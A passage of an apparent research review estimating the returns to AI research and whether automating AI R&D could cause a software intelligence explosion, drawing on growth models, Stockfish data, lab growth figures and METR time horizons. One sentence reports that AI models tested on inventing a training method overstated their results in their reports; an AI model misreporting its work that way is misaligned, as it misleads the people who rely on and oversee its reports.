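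Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread through both production and research, with λ = 1 and β = 3, so r is only 1/3. Growth can still explode, because output can be invested in more machines and ideas make each machine better at its tasks. If automation continues at the pace of the past 70 years, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and the model diverges by around 2060. That result requires people's share of tasks to shrink towards zero. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. In the slower scenario, though, the paths with and without this limit are indistinguishable for 75 years.

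Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates support the emphasis on automating new tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have missed out on at least 87% of later TFP growth, even if machines had improved just as much. But Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to score lists of tasks year by year, which they call a "heroic measurement". Halving the measured pace of automation removes nearly all of the estimated advantage of machines over people in the private business sector.

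Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. Using Jones and Tonetti's own equations, one can estimate the speed required. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones, which eases the shortage there. With σ at 0.3 and a stable capital share, each 1% a year by which people's share of tasks shrinks adds about 1.4 percentage points to income growth. That share starts out shrinking by 1.7% a year in the slower scenario and by 4% in the faster one. To reach Davidson's 30% threshold, it would have to shrink by about 21% a year, halving every three to four years.

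So the weak-links model and the explosive one differ mainly in the speed of automation. Davidson's median of three years to go from 20% to 100% would be much faster than explosive growth requires, but it describes the tasks AI could readily take over. The 21% applies to tasks that businesses and laboratories have actually automated, which could lag far behind because of regulation or slow adoption.

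## How large the returns to research are in AI software

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates when r is above 1. For the US economy as a whole, r is far lower, at about 0.32 on the figures of Bloom and colleagues and 0.25 in a replication by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Estimates for software are much higher, but most are close enough to 1 that the choice of data and method determines whether they are above or below it.

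### Chess engines and other software

The best data that Epoch AI found come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Whenever its developers adopt a change, they estimate how much it adds to the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Extra computing time also raises the rating by a known amount, so Epoch AI could express each change as the extra computing time that would have raised the rating equally. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

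The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The data don't rule out a value of 1, which is little more than one standard error away. Erdil and colleagues, who describe the method in full, also had to allow for a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks. Because the tests use computing time, the estimate reflects the returns to running more experiments as well as to having more people think of ideas.

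For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate of efficiency and the number of people publishing research in the field. It started from a wide range of values for r and updated on that single data point. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists the central estimates: 1.1 for linear programming (a common optimisation method), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true. One data point per field is not enough to check whether Jones's equation fits, and none of the estimates differs significantly from 1. For computer vision, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4.

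The threshold of 1 also doesn't strictly apply to the estimates for vision and reinforcement learning, because the first concerns the computing needed to train a system and the second concerns the amount of training data. Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than the rest because its data are the best. It also warns that software and hardware have improved at similar rates in the past, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. If so, the returns would fall once the stock of chips stopped growing.

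### From 1.4 up to 4 and down to 1.2

Forethought's report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that r is probably above 1. For language models, the computing needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, and the price of running one has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021. Eth and Davidson settle on a halving time of 6 months for both training and running. They think this still understates progress because it leaves out new abilities, such as holding a useful conversation.

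In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate those missing gains and the effect of a fixed stock of chips. They started with the estimate for computer vision and adjusted it in five steps.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
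| Add improvements made after initial training, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are based on evidence. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of AI workers, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden used 2. To adjust for hardware scale, they compared two measurements of efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held performance at a fixed level, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiplied r by 9/16.

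The final estimate of 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Davidson and Houlden therefore allow a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance of acceleration at about 60%. That percentage follows from the range, since spreading probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6 puts 58% of it above 1. Even at an r of 1.2, they expect progress to speed up only until training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten, and then to slow.

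### What OpenAI's growth implies

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models directly in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). They first measured research effort by the number of published papers on language, which gave an r of about 1.9, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. But this count leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on a type of connection between layers that was heavily inspired by work in computer vision.

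Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged the paper-based estimates for language, vision and reinforcement learning, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. From these averages, they calculated that fully automated research would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. A λ above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, the opposite of the effect of duplicated work. With the same r, the time rises to about two years if λ is 1, and to about three if λ is 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use.

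Ho and Whitfill's other method uses the growth of OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In steady growth, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, which here combines computing with staff. In log terms, software efficiency grew at about 1.1 a year (roughly a tripling), computing at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Computing made up about two thirds of research spending, so it gets a weight of two thirds:

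r = 1.1 / (2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This r applies when computing and staff grow together, but in a software intelligence explosion only AI labour grows. If better software can't replace the chips that experiments need, a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by a third of a percent. The effective returns then fall to a third of 0.96, or 0.32, which happens to equal the figure for the whole US economy. The same correction reduces the paper-based 1.9 to about 0.6.

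The 1.1 figure for efficiency gains may be out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 1.8 in log terms. As a sensitivity check, using 1.8 in the same calculation raises r to about 1.6, and the effective returns with fixed chips to about 0.5. The newer rate therefore puts returns clearly above 1 if AI labour can substitute for experiments, but they remain below 1 if chips limit research as much as this calculation assumes.

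Both rates concern the computing needed to train a model, but they measure slightly different things. The older work on language models mostly measures the computing a model needs to predict text with a given accuracy. The newer estimate compares models on a common scale built from many benchmarks, so it can also capture improvements in how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. Neither rate measures how many AI researchers a given number of chips can run. The sixfold figure is therefore a reason to doubt that r is as low as 0.96, but 1.6 is not a better estimate of the same quantity.

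Chan and colleagues also note that computing and software improved together, so some of the apparent software progress may be due to larger training runs. The transformer, for example, brings much larger gains at high levels of computing than at low ones. This would make estimates of r too high for a world with fixed chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training, which would make r too low.

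### Whether more AI labour means more research

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour in AI research, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. If the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition on r applies. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing caps research effort, and progress could accelerate without limit only if β were negative, meaning that ideas became easier to find. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

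Whitfill and Wu used two versions of the model to estimate how easily labour can replace computing in AI research, and got opposite answers. When they treated all research computing as the input, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes labour and computing good substitutes. When they instead counted only experiments near the size of the largest models, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour could not replace experiments at all.

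The contradiction arises because a unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, since the models grew so quickly. In both versions, the companies shifted their spending from staff to computing. This shift suggests that computing can replace staff if its price is measured per unit, but that the companies could not do without it if its price is measured per frontier-sized experiment, because they then spent a larger share on it even as it became more expensive.

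The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, so the data could hardly have shown that number changing with prices. The estimate of 2.58 uses somewhat better data but does not account for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments.

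Even with unlimited chips, researchers may not be able to divide up all the work, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The usual equation leaves out this constraint, so it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in ten minutes. Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Setting λ below 1 doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the gain from each doubling of researchers without limiting the total gain.

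Trammell adds such a ceiling, which rises as the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. An r above 1 is then still necessary for a software intelligence explosion, but no longer sufficient. If the tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, an r above 1 is still enough. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but it takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

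AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can start with everything the others have learned. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies tend to share blind spots, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

It is also unclear whether current AI systems can do the most important part of research, which is inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI systems tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the published method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, even though their experiments cost thousands of dollars. Their reports also overstated the results. Two newer models did better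 but already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. The test covered only one method, but the result is a reason not to count every copy of a model as a full researcher.

However, AI can speed up research without inventing whole methods. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on progress at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR also saw no sign of bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is good evidence that automation already matters, but it doesn't determine r, because automation can raise the pace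 for a while even when r is below 1.

### Efficiency and capability

The usual equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) gives this example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and proposes a model that separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing on those tasks.

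A software intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns to research, and both must exceed 1.

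Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, or 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. The 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements, with half the weight on the first. The last column shows the returns implied by each measurement alone.

| What the measurement covers | Growth per year (log) | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
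| Running a model at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| Training a language model to a fixed standard | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| Training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The first measurement is closest to the quantity the model uses, because the computing power needed to run AI determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. But it covers few models and less than two years. The last measurement comes from a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. Of a roughly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If future gains depended as heavily on larger training runs, a fixed stock of chips would make an explosion very unlikely.

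The growth of research staff is just as debatable. Tadepalli uses the headcount of leading AI companies since late 2022, which more than doubled each year. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate would roughly quadruple the estimated returns. The same choice between narrow and broad measures made the figures for corn uncertain. The 95% range doesn't allow for such slow growth in staff.

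Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. Tadepalli assumes that AI automates shorter tasks first, and estimates how much work is in longer tasks from the time people take to complete METR's test tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

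In log terms, the time horizon grew at 1.93 a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that to software, with the rest due to more computing. A factor of 1.31 converts this into the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61:

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli's more exact figure is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. The 0.61 comes from models of the wider economy because nobody has estimated it for AI research.

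Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The model also leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. A more robust result is that efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the growth rate of the time horizon would remove almost none.

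For that reason, METR's latest time-horizon figures have only a limited effect on the chance of an explosion in the simulations. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the 4.3 months that Tadepalli used. With everything else unchanged, this raises capability returns from 3.45 to about 4.1. Efficiency returns stay at 1.07, because a time horizon measures how long a task AI can complete, not how much computing it needs. The same software advances might also have made AI cheaper to run, but showing that would take separate data on costs. Even if the capability condition were certain to hold, the share of simulations with an explosion would rise only from 49% to 56%.
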